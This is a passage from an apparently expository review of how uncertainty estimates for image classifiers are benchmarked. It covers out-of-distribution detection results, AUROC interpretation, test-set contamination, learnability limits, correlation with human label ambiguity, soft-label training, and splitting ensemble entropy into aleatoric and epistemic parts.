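u(x) = −log Σ_c π_c N(f(x); μ_c, Σ_c)

In this formula, π_c is the share of training images in class c, and N is the height of that class's bell-shaped distribution at f(x). DDU also limits how strongly each layer can stretch or compress the differences between images, so that very different images should also have clearly different features. DDU does not need any unfamiliar examples.

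The most obvious explanation for the gap between them is the training on severity-two images, which Mucsányi and colleagues credit for Mahalanobis's success. Two other factors may also contribute, but the benchmark did not test them separately.

One difference between Mahalanobis and DDU is which layers they use. Training a classifier to give sharp and blurred images of a penguin the same label encourages its last layers to discard information about the blur. Earlier layers keep more information about noise and sharpness. Mahalanobis can give those earlier layers a large weight, while DDU does not use them.

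DDU and Mahalanobis also differ in how much data they use to estimate each covariance matrix. DDU estimates a separate matrix for each class. ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class, and the last features of a ResNet-50 are 2,048 numbers. The features of 1,280 images can vary around their average in at most 1,279 independent directions, so the estimate has no variation in the remaining 769, and the formula cannot be computed without assuming some variance there. Mahalanobis avoids this problem because it shares one matrix among all classes at each layer and estimates it from all 1.28 million images.

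Both methods lack information that an ensemble provides. Yoon and Kim (2026) point out in *Courtroom Analogy* that distance-based methods measure proximity but do not produce a distribution over class probabilities. A large distance shows that an image is unusual for the network, but not which labels remain plausible or how much the prediction might change with more training.

### New classes, near and far

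Hofman and colleagues tested new classes instead of corruption, with the measure of epistemic uncertainty from the paper that introduced each method. For ImageNet, the near result is an average over SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far result is an average over iNaturalist and Textures. These are some of their AUROCs, averaged over three runs:

| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
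|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credal relative likelihood | 0.806 | 0.827 | 0.917 | 0.951 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| Laplace | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Baseline | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| EDL | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.861 | 0.890 |
| DDU | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
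| Sub-ensemble | 0.681 | 0.733 | 0.502 | 0.498 |
| PostNet | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.837 | 0.887 |

DDU is the clearest example of how the choice of test set can change the verdict on a method. It is well below the baseline on near ImageNet classes, but above it on far ones and on both kinds of CIFAR-10 test. Tested only on CIFAR-10 or on far images, it would have looked like an improvement. The CIFAR-10 results also fit the explanation based on covariance matrices, because the network there has 512 features and about 4,500 training images per class, which is enough data for DDU to estimate each matrix. Its success on far ImageNet images suggests that a poor estimate does less harm when the features are far from every class.

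The Laplace approximation also changes places with the baseline. It is ahead on both ImageNet tests and behind on both CIFAR-10 tests.

On far ImageNet images, the best method leads the baseline by 0.049, so it puts about five more pairs per hundred in the right order. On near classes, the largest lead is 0.029. In abstained prediction on ImageNet, the largest lead was 0.008. Abstained prediction is measured on a different scale, but Hofman and colleagues draw the same contrast between the tasks and call the baseline "clearly outperformed" on far images.

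Most methods don't improve on the baseline. Of the 23 that Hofman and colleagues compared with it on ImageNet, ten did better on near classes and nine on far ones, in one case by only 0.001. The best result on near classes, 0.806, still leaves almost a fifth of the pairs in the wrong order.

The baseline is hardly better on far images than on near ones, at 0.779 and 0.777. Softmax compares the known classes only with each other, so a stranger image does not necessarily produce more uncertainty. For example, a close-up of a scaly surface may look unlike any photograph in ImageNet and still match one of its snake classes much better than any other class.

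Both leading methods use credal sets, which are collections of probability distributions considered plausible for an image. The credal wrapper builds one from an ensemble by taking the lowest and highest probability that any member gives each class and allowing every distribution within those limits. Its score is the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest. When five networks give penguin probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the set runs from 0.1 to 0.9. The highest entropy is 0.69 and the lowest is 0.33, which gives a score of 0.37 when calculated from the unrounded values. When all five networks give 0.5, the score is zero.

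Hofman and colleagues used the same ten trained networks for the credal wrapper as for the deep ensemble, so the wrapper's lead of 0.017 on near ImageNet classes and 0.008 on far ones comes from how it uses the networks' outputs. Credal relative likelihood instead changes the training and gives the networks strong initial biases towards different classes. Training should largely correct these biases on familiar images, but they may persist on unfamiliar ones and make the networks disagree, which would explain the method's good results.

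A high AUAC doesn't guarantee good OOD detection. On CIFAR-10, the sub-ensemble had an AUAC of 0.994, slightly above the baseline's 0.993, but its OOD scores were no better than guessing. Its members share part of the network, so they may agree too closely for their disagreement to be informative. NatPN, a later relative of PostNet, did even worse on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.256 on near images and 0.220 on far ones. An AUROC below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed, so NatPN was usually more certain about unfamiliar images than about familiar ones.

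EDL and PostNet perform weakly on ImageNet even though they were designed to output little evidence for images unlike the training data. Hofman and colleagues see these results as support for earlier criticism of evidential methods. Yoon and Kim, who propose an evidential method themselves, also cite work that questions whether a network can learn meaningful epistemic uncertainty from one label per image. PostNet's compression to 16 features may also contribute to its weak results, since it leaves little room to separate new classes from known ones. PostNet does much better on CIFAR-10, where six features have to separate only ten classes.

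### What an AUROC of 0.8 means in use

An AUROC of 0.8 is well above guessing, but a detector with this score can still be hard to use. Suppose that the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images both follow bell curves of the same width. An AUROC of 0.8 then means that the centres of the curves are 1.19 standard deviations apart. Two cut-offs give these results:

| Share of unfamiliar images caught | Share of familiar images flagged by mistake |
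|---|---|
| 50% | 12% |
| 95% | 68% |

An operator who wants to catch nearly all the unfamiliar images would also have to review two thirds of the familiar ones. With an AUROC of 0.95, that share would fall to 25 per cent at the same detection rate. Real scores do not follow bell curves exactly, so these figures are only a guide.

The test also uses equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, but unfamiliar images may be rarer in practice. AUROC doesn't depend on the proportions, but the share of flagged images that are unfamiliar does. At the stricter cut-off, that share is 58 per cent in an equal mixture. If only one image in a hundred is unfamiliar, it drops to 1.4 per cent.

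### Test sets that contain familiar objects

A photograph from a set of supposedly unfamiliar images may show a known class. For instance, a picture collected to show a new kind of harness may also contain a dog breed that is in ImageNet. A classifier that confidently names the breed is right, but its low uncertainty score counts as a failure in the test.

This has been a serious problem for ImageNet. Julian Bitterwolf, Maximilian Müller and Matthias Hein reported in 2023 that in some of the test sets then in use, more than half of the images contained an object from an ImageNet class. They built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") as a replacement and inspected every image. They also released cleaned samples from 11 older test sets, totalling 2,715 images, and 17 sets of artificial images, each designed to test for a particular weakness.

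The effect on AUROC is easy to estimate. Let s be the share of supposedly unfamiliar images that are really familiar, and suppose that their scores are distributed like those of other familiar images. A detector that would have an AUROC of A on a clean set then gets

(1 − s)A + s/2

If half the images are faulty, a perfect detector gets only 0.75, and one that would get 0.80 on clean images gets 0.65. The gap between a better method and a worse one also halves. Contamination can therefore make OOD detection look harder than it is and make good methods look more alike. It can also improve a poor classifier's result, because a network that fails to recognise the dog may give the picture a high uncertainty score, which counts as a correct detection.

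Contamination cannot fully explain the low scores in *probly*. For a perfect detector to have an AUROC of only 0.806 on the near sets, an average of 39 per cent of their images would have to be faulty. NINCO makes up half of that average and should contain almost no faulty images, so nearly four fifths of SSB-hard would have to be faulty.

### Whether the task can be learned at all

A detector that learns only from familiar images has to distinguish them from unfamiliar ones without seeing any examples of the latter. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Zhen Fang and colleagues study when this is possible. In their framework, an algorithm trains on labelled images from the familiar source and is tested on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones. The task is learnable if, as the training set grows, the algorithm's expected error approaches that of the best detector it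 could have chosen. This must hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar sources that the problem allows.

Fang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do so if the problem allows every possible combination. The main difficulty is overlap, as a small example can show. Suppose that a fifth of the training photographs of penguins, seals and beavers are dark silhouettes, and that half the images in use will be unfamiliar. The detector recognises every unfamiliar image that isn't a silhouette, but it cannot tell a familiar silhouette from an unfamiliar one. It must accept all silhouettes or reject them all. The table gives its total error rate in two possible situations:

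| Situation | Accept silhouettes | Reject silhouettes |
|---|---|---|
| No unfamiliar images are silhouettes | 0 | 0.10 |
| 60% of unfamiliar images are silhouettes | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The training images are the same in both situations, but accepting silhouettes is better in one and rejecting them is better in the other. The algorithm's error may be 0.20 above the best detector's if it accepts them, and 0.10 above if it rejects them. Rejecting them at random with probability two thirds minimises the worst case, but the expected error is still 0.067 above the best detector's in both situations. Adding a million familiar photographs to the training set would not help, because none of them shows what the unfamiliar images will look like.

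Fang and colleagues also prove that learning to detect unfamiliar images is impossible for some problems even though familiar and unfamiliar images never overlap, if the number of possible inputs is infinite and the detector's flexibility is limited.

These theorems depend on demanding assumptions, and Fang and colleagues note that some may not hold in practice. They prove that the task is learnable in certain restricted settings, including some with a finite number of possible inputs. Digital images are finite in number, but there are so many that this alone gives no useful guarantee.

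A more practical reply is that a user rarely needs protection against every possible image. A hospital may know that its main risk is a new type of scanner and can collect a few scans from one. Those scans give the algorithm the information about unfamiliar images that the theorems assume it lacks. Mahalanobis benefited from such information about severity-two corruption and led at that severity, but it lost that lead when the severity changed.

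The theorems also do not determine how large the unavoidable error is on a particular test set, such as whether the best possible AUROC on NINCO is 0.82 or 0.99. They do show that more familiar data alone cannot produce a detector that works for every kind of unfamiliar image.

### Whether detectors answer the right question

Yucen Lily Li and colleagues raise a different objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025). They argue that training a classifier only on familiar classes does not teach it to recognise anything else, and that neither its uncertainty nor its features can be relied on to identify unfamiliar images.

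One example is a classifier for cats and dogs that receives a picture of an aeroplane. Its probabilities show only which of the two labels fits better. If the aeroplane happens to have a feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier may be very confident, although the picture resembles neither animal. A familiar photograph may be hard to classify because the animal is half hidden. In that case, a score based on uncertainty flags the familiar photograph as unfamiliar and fails to flag the aeroplane.

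Feature-based methods have a related problem. The network learns features that help to tell cats from dogs, and it may discard whatever distinguishes both from aeroplanes. If an aeroplane has the same features as a typical cat, Mahalanobis and DDU will place it near the centre of the cat class, while a familiar cat in an odd pose may lie further out. Distance in feature space then measures how unusual an image is in the respects that matter for the label, not whether it comes from a different source.

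If a share s of the unfamiliar images have features distributed exactly like those of familiar images, no score computed from those features can have an AUROC above 1 − s/2. A perfect detector has the same limit on a contaminated test set, where the fault lies in the data rather than the network. A researcher therefore has to look at the images to find out whether the network or the test set lowered the AUROC.

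Li and colleagues also consider several common remedies, such as larger models, more data, ensembles, and training on examples of unfamiliar images, and conclude that none removes the basic mismatch. Ensembles, for instance, help only if their members disagree about unfamiliar images. If five networks all separate cats from dogs by the same feature, they may all be confident about the same image of an aeroplane.

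Uncertainty scores are of some use for the task, because unfamiliar images tend to get higher scores. This is why the baseline reaches 0.78 on new ImageNet classes. However, the argument implies that better scoring cannot remove all the errors. The *probly* results neither confirm nor refute this. The credal wrapper improved on the deep ensemble with the same networks, so the formula caused some of the errors, but the gains were small and nobody has measured how many of the remaining errors come from the features.

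The mismatch may also not matter to some users. Someone who only wants to avoid wrong answers has no reason to flag a slightly blurred penguin that the classifier labels correctly. For this user, a low uncertainty score is right, and the test with corrupted images measures the wrong thing. This defence does not extend to new classes. If the classifier has no aeroplane class, any label it gives an aeroplane is wrong, so the score should flag the image whether the user cares about the source of the error or only about the answer.

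Richer features could reduce the overlap that Li and colleagues describe. In vision-language models such as CLIP, training on captions favours features that distinguish an aeroplane from a cat, even if a user later uses the model only to classify pets. However, the training images of such a model very likely include aeroplanes, so an aeroplane is outside the user's list of classes without being new to the model. Detecting it is useful, but it is weak evidence that the model's score would rise on an image of something it has not learned.

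## Testing whether a score tracks ambiguity

A photograph of a known class in an ordinary style can still leave people unsure whether it shows a cat or a dog. To test whether an uncertainty score is higher for such images, researchers compute the score's rank correlation with the entropy of annotators' votes on each image's label.

### From votes to a rank correlation

Suppose 50 people label a small, blurred photograph, and 30 choose cat, 15 dog and 5 deer. The soft label is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and its entropy is

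H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90

A unanimous vote has an entropy of 0, and an even split among ten classes has the maximum, 2.30. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) uses the same measure but divides it by this maximum, which turns 0.90 into 0.39. Dividing every image's entropy by the same number keeps the images in the same order, so it doesn't change the rank correlation.

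A classifier might give the three animals probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, with an entropy of 0.52. The test compares the image's rank by uncertainty score with its rank by human disagreement, not the values 0.52 and 0.90 themselves. If the image ranks 9,400th of 10,000 by human disagreement and 8,100th by uncertainty score, the difference of 1,300 places lowers the correlation.

Entropy also does not depend on which classes are in doubt. A classifier that gave probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to frog, ship and truck would have the same entropy as the human votes. A high correlation therefore means the classifier is unsure about the same images as people, but it may be unsure between different classes.

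In real vote data, many images tie because every unanimous image has an entropy of zero. The formula from the six-image example does not allow for ties, so researchers give tied images the average of the ranks they occupy and compute the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. If 7,000 of 10,000 images are unanimous, each gets rank 3,500.5.

### How the annotators voted

Mucsányi and colleagues took their votes from two existing datasets, whose creators had asked people different questions:

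| | CIFAR-10H | ImageNet-ReaL |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Images with new votes | All | 24,889 |
| Votes | About 51 per image | 5 per candidate label |
| Question | Which of the ten classes is it? | Is each of these labels present? |

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected the votes for CIFAR-10H. Each participant saw 200 CIFAR-10 test images and clicked one of ten class names for each, as quickly and accurately as possible. An obvious image appeared every 20 trials as an attention check, and they removed the 14 people who scored below 75 per cent on these checks. They chose CIFAR-10 partly because its images are small, which makes them harder to recognise. People rarely disagree about sharp photographs of clearly distinct classes, so a modest number of votes on those would show little disagreement.

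Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) instead created ImageNet-ReaL, described in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, to correct faulty labels in the ImageNet validation set, which researchers commonly use for testing. Choosing from 1,000 class names is impractical, so they used six networks to propose about seven candidate labels per image. Where all the networks' predictions matched the original label, they kept it without human review. For the other images, five people judged each candidate, answering "yes" if they were 95 per cent sure the object was present, "no" if 95 per cent sure it was absent, and "maybe" otherwise.

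About half the images therefore have no new human votes. A test that counts them as unanimous treats them as clear because classifiers agreed on them. An image that is easy for six networks is probably easy for a seventh, so part of the correlation on ImageNet may reflect agreement between classifiers rather than with people.

### When disagreement is not ambiguity

The entropy of a soft label can be high even when annotators agree about what an image shows, which is a problem for this test. For a photograph of a desk with a monitor on it, all five annotators can answer "yes" to both labels. If a researcher turns their answers into a soft label by dividing the "yes" votes between the labels, each label gets 0.5. The entropy is 0.69, the same as for a blurred animal that half the annotators call a penguin and half a seal.

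Such images are common in ImageNet. Beyer and colleagues found that about 29 per cent of the images they re-annotated either contain several objects or belong to a category listed as more than one class, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses" or "laptop" and "notebook". That is about 7,200 images, or 14 per cent of the whole set. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) examined the same set more thoroughly and found that 33.3 per cent of the images need several labels. They also judged about 12 per cent of the original labels to be wrong, and found no object from any ImageNet class in 3.8 per cent of the images.

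Whether an image with two objects counts as ambiguous depends on what the user wants to know. If the classifier must name one class for a photo of a desk and a monitor, even a perfect view of both does not determine which one the dataset's label names. This uncertainty comes from the image and the labelling rules, and more training on similar images may not remove it. But if the user wants to know what the image contains, the answer is clear. For example, a hospital has no reason to retake a sharp scan just because it shows two conditions.

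When an image contains several objects, classifiers can also learn which one the original label tends to name. For "desktop computer" images, picking at random among the correct labels would match the original label 29.9 per cent of the time, but two strong networks tested by Beyer and colleagues matched it 71.1 per cent of the time. Their low uncertainty is reasonable when predicting ImageNet's label, but a test based on human votes penalises it.

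*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes a way of collecting votes that could separate images with several clear objects from images with one ambiguous object. For 10,000 ImageNet images, annotators chose one label for each distinct object. Two clear objects would each get a unanimous vote, while a blurred animal would still divide the annotators.

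People may also disagree because they lack knowledge. An amateur may hesitate between two dog breeds that a breeder can easily tell apart. Beyer and colleagues found that their annotators often made mistakes on animal classes, so they counted the original label as a sixth vote when correcting the labels for animals. In these cases the votes partly measure the annotators' epistemic uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues accept this in their work with soft labels. They treat the annotation process as part of the source of the data and do not ask why the annotators were unsure.

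Two newer datasets suggest that votes nevertheless reflect real ambiguity. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) compares human answers for ordinary handwritten digits and deliberately ambiguous ones. The answers showed little uncertainty for the ordinary digits. For the ambiguous ones, uncertainty was higher on average and varied more. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), three experts estimated the probability that an object belonged to a given class. They typically gave clear cases 0.75 to 0.85, ambiguous ones 0.4 to 0.5 and incorrect ones 0.15 to 0.3, broadly in line with soft labels from a larger group's votes.

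### Results on ImageNet

In the test by Mucsányi and colleagues, the scores from almost all methods had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46 with the entropy of the ImageNet-ReaL votes. The scores tend to be higher on images that people disagree about, but ranking images by score gives a very different order from ranking them by vote entropy. No method was clearly better than the rest.

The Mahalanobis score had a near-zero correlation with ambiguity. The researchers count this as a strength in a method for detecting unfamiliar images, because ambiguity in a familiar image does not affect the score.

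Apart from Mahalanobis, the methods score about as close together here as they did in correctness prediction. Most AUROCs there were within 0.014 of the baseline, a range of 0.028. AUROC runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction, so on a scale from 0 to 1 that range doubles to 0.056, compared with 0.09 for the correlations with ambiguity. These correlations are somewhat more spread out, and they lie in the lower half of their scale. Similar results from many methods therefore do not show that a task is solved. The methods may share a limitation, such as training on a single label per image.

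Mucsányi and colleagues replaced the shallow ensemble's best aggregator with the average entropy of its members' predictions, the formula intended for aleatoric uncertainty. The ensemble's result then fell to the baseline's level. As with OOD detection, training settings chosen for this task might have produced better results.

### Did the annotators disagree at all?

The exact amount of disagreement is a noisy measurement, so Mucsányi and colleagues also ran a yes-or-no version of the test, scored by AUROC. Images with any disagreement count as positive and unanimous images as negative.

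On ImageNet, this version ranked the methods quite differently. The researchers conclude that the methods also differ in how well they order the disputed images relative to each other, which the yes-or-no test ignores. On CIFAR-10, the ranking of the methods stayed the same except for MC Dropout. This may be because most of the rank correlation there comes from separating disputed images from unanimous ones, or because nearly all the methods order the disputed images about equally well.

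The yes-or-no version removes some noise but is more sensitive to careless votes. Suppose every annotator clicks the wrong name 1 per cent of the time. About 5 per cent of clear images would then count as disputed with five votes each, and about 39 per cent with fifty. The full ranking is less affected, because it places an image with one stray vote in fifty well below one with an even split.

### A different order on CIFAR-10

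The choice of dataset affects this test more than any other in the benchmark. Mucsányi and colleagues used each of thirteen measures to rank the methods on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, then compared the two rankings. When they ranked methods by how well their scores correlated with ambiguity, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.084, the lowest of the thirteen. For the yes-or-no version of the test, it was 0.292.

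The method that adds an output to predict whether the classifier is right had the highest average correlation with ambiguity on CIFAR-10. The method that predicts the training loss was also among the best, as was SWAG, which estimates a range of plausible weights from versions of the network saved during training. Both had been below the baseline on ImageNet. The researchers find the success of correctness prediction reasonable because they expect ambiguity to be the main reason for errors on ordinary test images.

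They attribute the difference between the datasets partly to how the annotators voted. In CIFAR-10H, people had to choose one class for a tiny image, so much of the disagreement probably comes from poor visibility. In ImageNet-ReaL, annotators could accept several labels for a larger photograph, and more of the apparent disagreement comes from multiple objects and overlapping class names. A method could recognise one kind of image well and the other poorly. On ImageNet, methods with higher classification accuracy also tended to correlate better with ambiguity, while on CIFAR-10 the correlation with ambiguity varied more independently of the other measures.

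These results make it risky to choose a method for aleatoric uncertainty by its rank on either dataset. A user would do better to collect several votes for some of their own images, with instructions that match the kind of ambiguity they care about.

### The ceiling set by ties

No method can reach a correlation of 1 on this test, so 0.46 is closer to the best achievable result than it looks. Images with unanimous votes all have an ambiguity of zero, but a typical uncertainty score gives almost every image a different value, so it ranks images that the votes leave tied. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that ties lower the best achievable correlation, and say that its value is unknown.

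A simple case shows the size of the effect. This calculation and the others in the rest of the discussion of ceilings are not part of the benchmark. Let a share p of the images be unanimous, and let all the others have different entropies. The best score then ranks every unanimous image below every disputed one and puts the disputed ones in the right order. For a large number of images, its rank correlation is

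ρ_max = √(1 − p³)

This is because giving the unanimous images the same rank removes a share p³ of the variance in the ranks. The highest correlation a score can reach is the square root of the share that remains.

| Share of unanimous images | Highest possible rank correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 |
| 0.6 | 0.89 |
| 0.7 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.52 |

Kirchhof reports that annotators disagree on 29.9 per cent of ImageNet images, which implies that p is about 0.70 and the ceiling about 0.81. Kirchhof credits the figure to Beyer and colleagues, who published the annotators' individual answers but do not state the figure in their paper. Because each label has only a few votes, many disputed images also tie with each other, but even if all of them had the same entropy, the ceiling would only fall to 0.79.

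The ImageNet results are between 46 and 57 per cent of the maximum of 0.81. This comparison is more informative than the consistent differences between methods that Mucsányi and colleagues take as a hint of room for improvement, because methods could also differ consistently when they are all close to the maximum.

Correlations from different datasets are also hard to compare because the ceiling given by the formula depends on the share of unanimous images. Kirchhof mentions a four-class dataset in which people disagreed about 92.2 per cent of the images. Ties among unanimous images would hardly lower the ceiling there, so a correlation of 0.46 would be a worse result than on ImageNet.

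The assumption that all disputed images have the same entropy allows a rough comparison with the other tasks, because the rank correlation then depends only on the AUROC of the yes-or-no test:

ρ = √(3p(1 − p)) · (2 · AUROC − 1)

With p at 0.70, correlations of 0.37 and 0.46 correspond to AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.79. The baseline had an AUROC of 0.78 for detecting new classes in *probly*. On a common scale, the methods may therefore be about as good at recognising disputed images as unfamiliar ones. The real votes are not all tied in this way, so the converted values are only approximate.

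### The ceiling set by few votes

Votes are a sample of what people in general would answer, and five are a very small sample. Suppose that 10 per cent of people would call a certain penguin a seal, so that the true entropy is 0.33. Five annotators would produce these results:

| Votes | Probability | Measured entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 59% | 0 |
| 4–1 | 33% | 0.50 |
| 3–2 | 8% | 0.67 |

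None of the possible results is close to 0.33, and the average of 0.22 is a third too low. The image would count as perfectly clear more than half the time. With fifty annotators, the chance of a unanimous vote falls to 0.5 per cent. CIFAR-10H, with about 51 votes per image, therefore measures this kind of disagreement much better than ImageNet-ReaL.

Collecting more votes only partly solves the problem. If 1 per cent of people would disagree with the majority label, fifty annotators would still all agree 61 per cent of the time.

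A hypothetical dataset shows how much this noise can lower the correlation. Half the images are completely clear, a quarter would divide people 90 to 10, and a quarter would divide them 60 to 40. A score equal to each image's true entropy would have a rank correlation with the measured entropy of 1 with unlimited votes, about 0.98 with fifty votes per image, and 0.79 with five. If the score also varied slightly at random among equally ambiguous images, as a real one would, the correlation with five votes would be 0.73.

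In this example, all five annotators agree on 67 per cent of the images, close to the share implied for ImageNet. Both 0.73 and 0.79 are far above 0.46, so the small number of votes alone probably does not explain the methods' results. But the example leaves out multiple objects, overlapping class names and annotators who do not know the animals, all of which could lower the ceiling further.

Collecting more votes per image would help show whether a low correlation comes from a poor score or from a poor measurement of ambiguity. A researcher could also split each image's annotators into two groups and correlate the groups' vote entropies across images. If the two groups ranked the images very differently, a classifier's low correlation would be weak evidence against its score.

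### Using votes to check predictions

Hofman and colleagues use soft labels in *probly* to check whether a prediction suits each image. One test evaluates credal sets, which did well in OOD detection. A credal set is a collection of plausible probability distributions, and the set for an image is correct if it contains the distribution of human votes. On CIFAR-10H, the credal methods whose sets contained the human distribution more often also produced larger sets, which are less informative about the image.

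Another test concerns conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels instead of a single one. It chooses the sets so that they contain the correct label for a given share of images, here 90 per cent. This guarantee applies only to the average over all images. If 80 per cent of images were clear and their sets always contained the correct label, the sets for the ambiguous 20 per cent could miss it half the time and the average would still be 90 per cent.

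When each image has several votes, researchers can check each set separately. If the votes for an image are 60 per cent penguin, 30 per cent seal and 10 per cent beaver, a set with penguin and seal covers 90 per cent of the votes and passes. A set with only penguin covers 60 per cent and fails.

Hofman and colleagues ran this check with four conformal methods on the microscope images of mouse bone that they also used to test calibration. Average coverage was very close to 90 per cent for all four, but only 74 to 79 per cent of the images passed individually. The method with the best result also had the largest sets, averaging 1.8 of the three classes against about 1.5 for the others.

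Some failures are due to the small number of votes. With 15 votes, one vote outside the set leaves coverage at 93 per cent, but two reduce it to 87 per cent and the image fails. Even so, the results illustrate that a method can meet its coverage guarantee on average without meeting it for each image.

### Training on the votes

An ordinary classifier is trained on one label per image, which doesn't show how often people disagree. To test whether networks could learn this directly, Peterson and colleagues trained them on the CIFAR-10H votes. They divided the 10,000 images into ten parts, trained on nine at a time and tested on the part left out.

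In one experiment, they took networks already trained on CIFAR-10 and trained them further with different kinds of label. They measured the cross-entropy between the predictions and the human votes, which is lower when the two distributions are closer. These are the results for three types of network:

| Labels used in further training | VGG | DenseNet | PyramidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
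| Mixup | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Soft labels for each class | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Soft labels for each image | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels, which softens the labels without using the votes. It achieved 85 per cent of the improvement from per-image soft labels for DenseNet, but only 9 per cent for PyramidNet. Part of that improvement can therefore come from making the network less confident in general. This would improve the cross-entropy even if the network had learned nothing about which images are ambiguous, but it might not improve the rank correlation.

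Soft labels for each image also worked better than soft labels for each class in all three networks. A network can learn from a class's soft label that people often confuse cats with dogs, but not which cat images they confuse. The further improvement suggests that the networks learned something about the ambiguity of individual images and could apply it to images they had not seen.

Soft labels also helped with ordinary classification. Across eight types of network, average accuracy rose from 83.5 to 84.5 per cent on other CIFAR-10 images, and from 49.4 to 51.4 per cent on a set of less familiar images, such as zebras that the network should label as horses. The networks also became much less confident when they were wrong, but only slightly less confident when they were right. This should help users who rely on confidence to find errors.

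*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for such training more generally. Because a classifier outputs a distribution over classes, the paper proposes using the distribution of votes as its target instead of the most popular class. Disagreement often reflects real differences in how people see an image, which a single label discards.

The main obstacle is the cost of collecting human votes. Peterson and colleagues collected 511,400 votes for 10,000 images and paid $1.50 for every 200, or about $3,800 in total. At the same rate, fifty votes for each of the 1.28 million ImageNet training images would cost about $480,000, and each vote would take longer because people would have to choose among 1,000 classes instead of ten.

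Researchers have looked for cheaper ways to get soft labels. *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes* (2025) describes earlier work in which a few annotators each name the most likely class with its probability, the next most likely class, and a class they can rule out. But people find it hard to give accurate probabilities, and this approach may still need several annotators. The paper instead proposes adding one piece of information to each ordinary label. This may be enough to train a classifier, but testing whether a score matches human disagreement still requires votes from several people.

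## Checking that two scores measure different things

A hospital deciding whether to retake a scan or call a specialist needs two scores, one that rises when an image is ambiguous and one that rises when the network has learned too little. Many methods offer such a pair. Researchers have to test that each score rises with its own kind of uncertainty and that it does not respond to the other kind. Without the second test, a single score for predictive uncertainty could pass the first test for both kinds, because it tends to rise in both situations. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) call this the "total uncertainty trap" in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*.

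### Splitting the entropy of an ensemble

The most common pair comes from a formula that splits the entropy of an ensemble's average prediction into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + I

Here M is the number of networks, pₘ is the list of class probabilities from network m, and p̄ is the average of these lists. The first term on the right is the mean entropy of the individual predictions, which serves as the aleatoric score. The remainder, I, is the mutual information, which serves as the epistemic score. It measures how much the individual predictions differ from their average, and is zero when all the predictions are the same.

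Three ensembles that choose between penguin and seal show how the split works. In each of them, the average probability of penguin is 0.5.

| Probability of penguin from each network | Total entropy | Mean entropy (aleatoric) | Mutual information (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.469 | 0.224 |

In the first ensemble, both networks split their probability evenly across the classes, so all the entropy counts as aleatoric. In the second, each network puts all its probability on a different class, so all the entropy counts as epistemic. The third has some of both.

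The formula has a built-in limit, which de Jong and colleagues take from earlier work by Lisa Wimmer and others. With K classes, the total can't exceed the logarithm of K. If every network spreads its probability for an image evenly over all the classes, the mean entropy already equals this maximum, so the mutual information has to be zero. The image then counts as purely ambiguous, even if the real reason for the even spread is that none of the networks has learned anything like it.

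### How closely the two parts agree

The simplest check is to compute both scores for every test image and correlate them. Mucsányi and colleagues did this for their twelve methods that produce a second-order distribution, and found rank correlations from 0.78 to 0.99 on ImageNet. If two scores follow a joint normal distribution, a rank correlation of 0.78 means they put about 79 per cent of image pairs in the same order, and 0.99 means about 96 per cent. Unrelated scores would agree on about half the pairs.

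On CIFAR-10, eleven of the twelve methods had correlations of at least 0.93. The Bregman decomposition, a different formula with an extra term for systematic error, gave similar results. Corrupting the images, which should mainly add epistemic uncertainty, lowered the correlations on ImageNet only slightly.

Some correlation between the two scores is unavoidable because ImageNet has relatively few training images of the kind that people find ambiguous, so a network also learns less about them. To estimate the size of this effect, Mucsányi and colleagues correlated the entropy of the human votes with each method's epistemic score from the Bregman decomposition. The correlation was at most 0.45 on ImageNet and 0.39 on CIFAR-10. The 0.39 came from SWAG, whose own two scores had a correlation above 0.99.

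The estimate of 0.45 could be too low, because ties and small numbers of votes lower any correlation with human disagreement. In the earlier example with five votes per image, even a very good score reached only 0.73. Dividing 0.45 by 0.73 as a rough correction gives 0.62, which is still below 0.78. The estimate could also be too high, because the epistemic scores may themselves respond to ambiguity.

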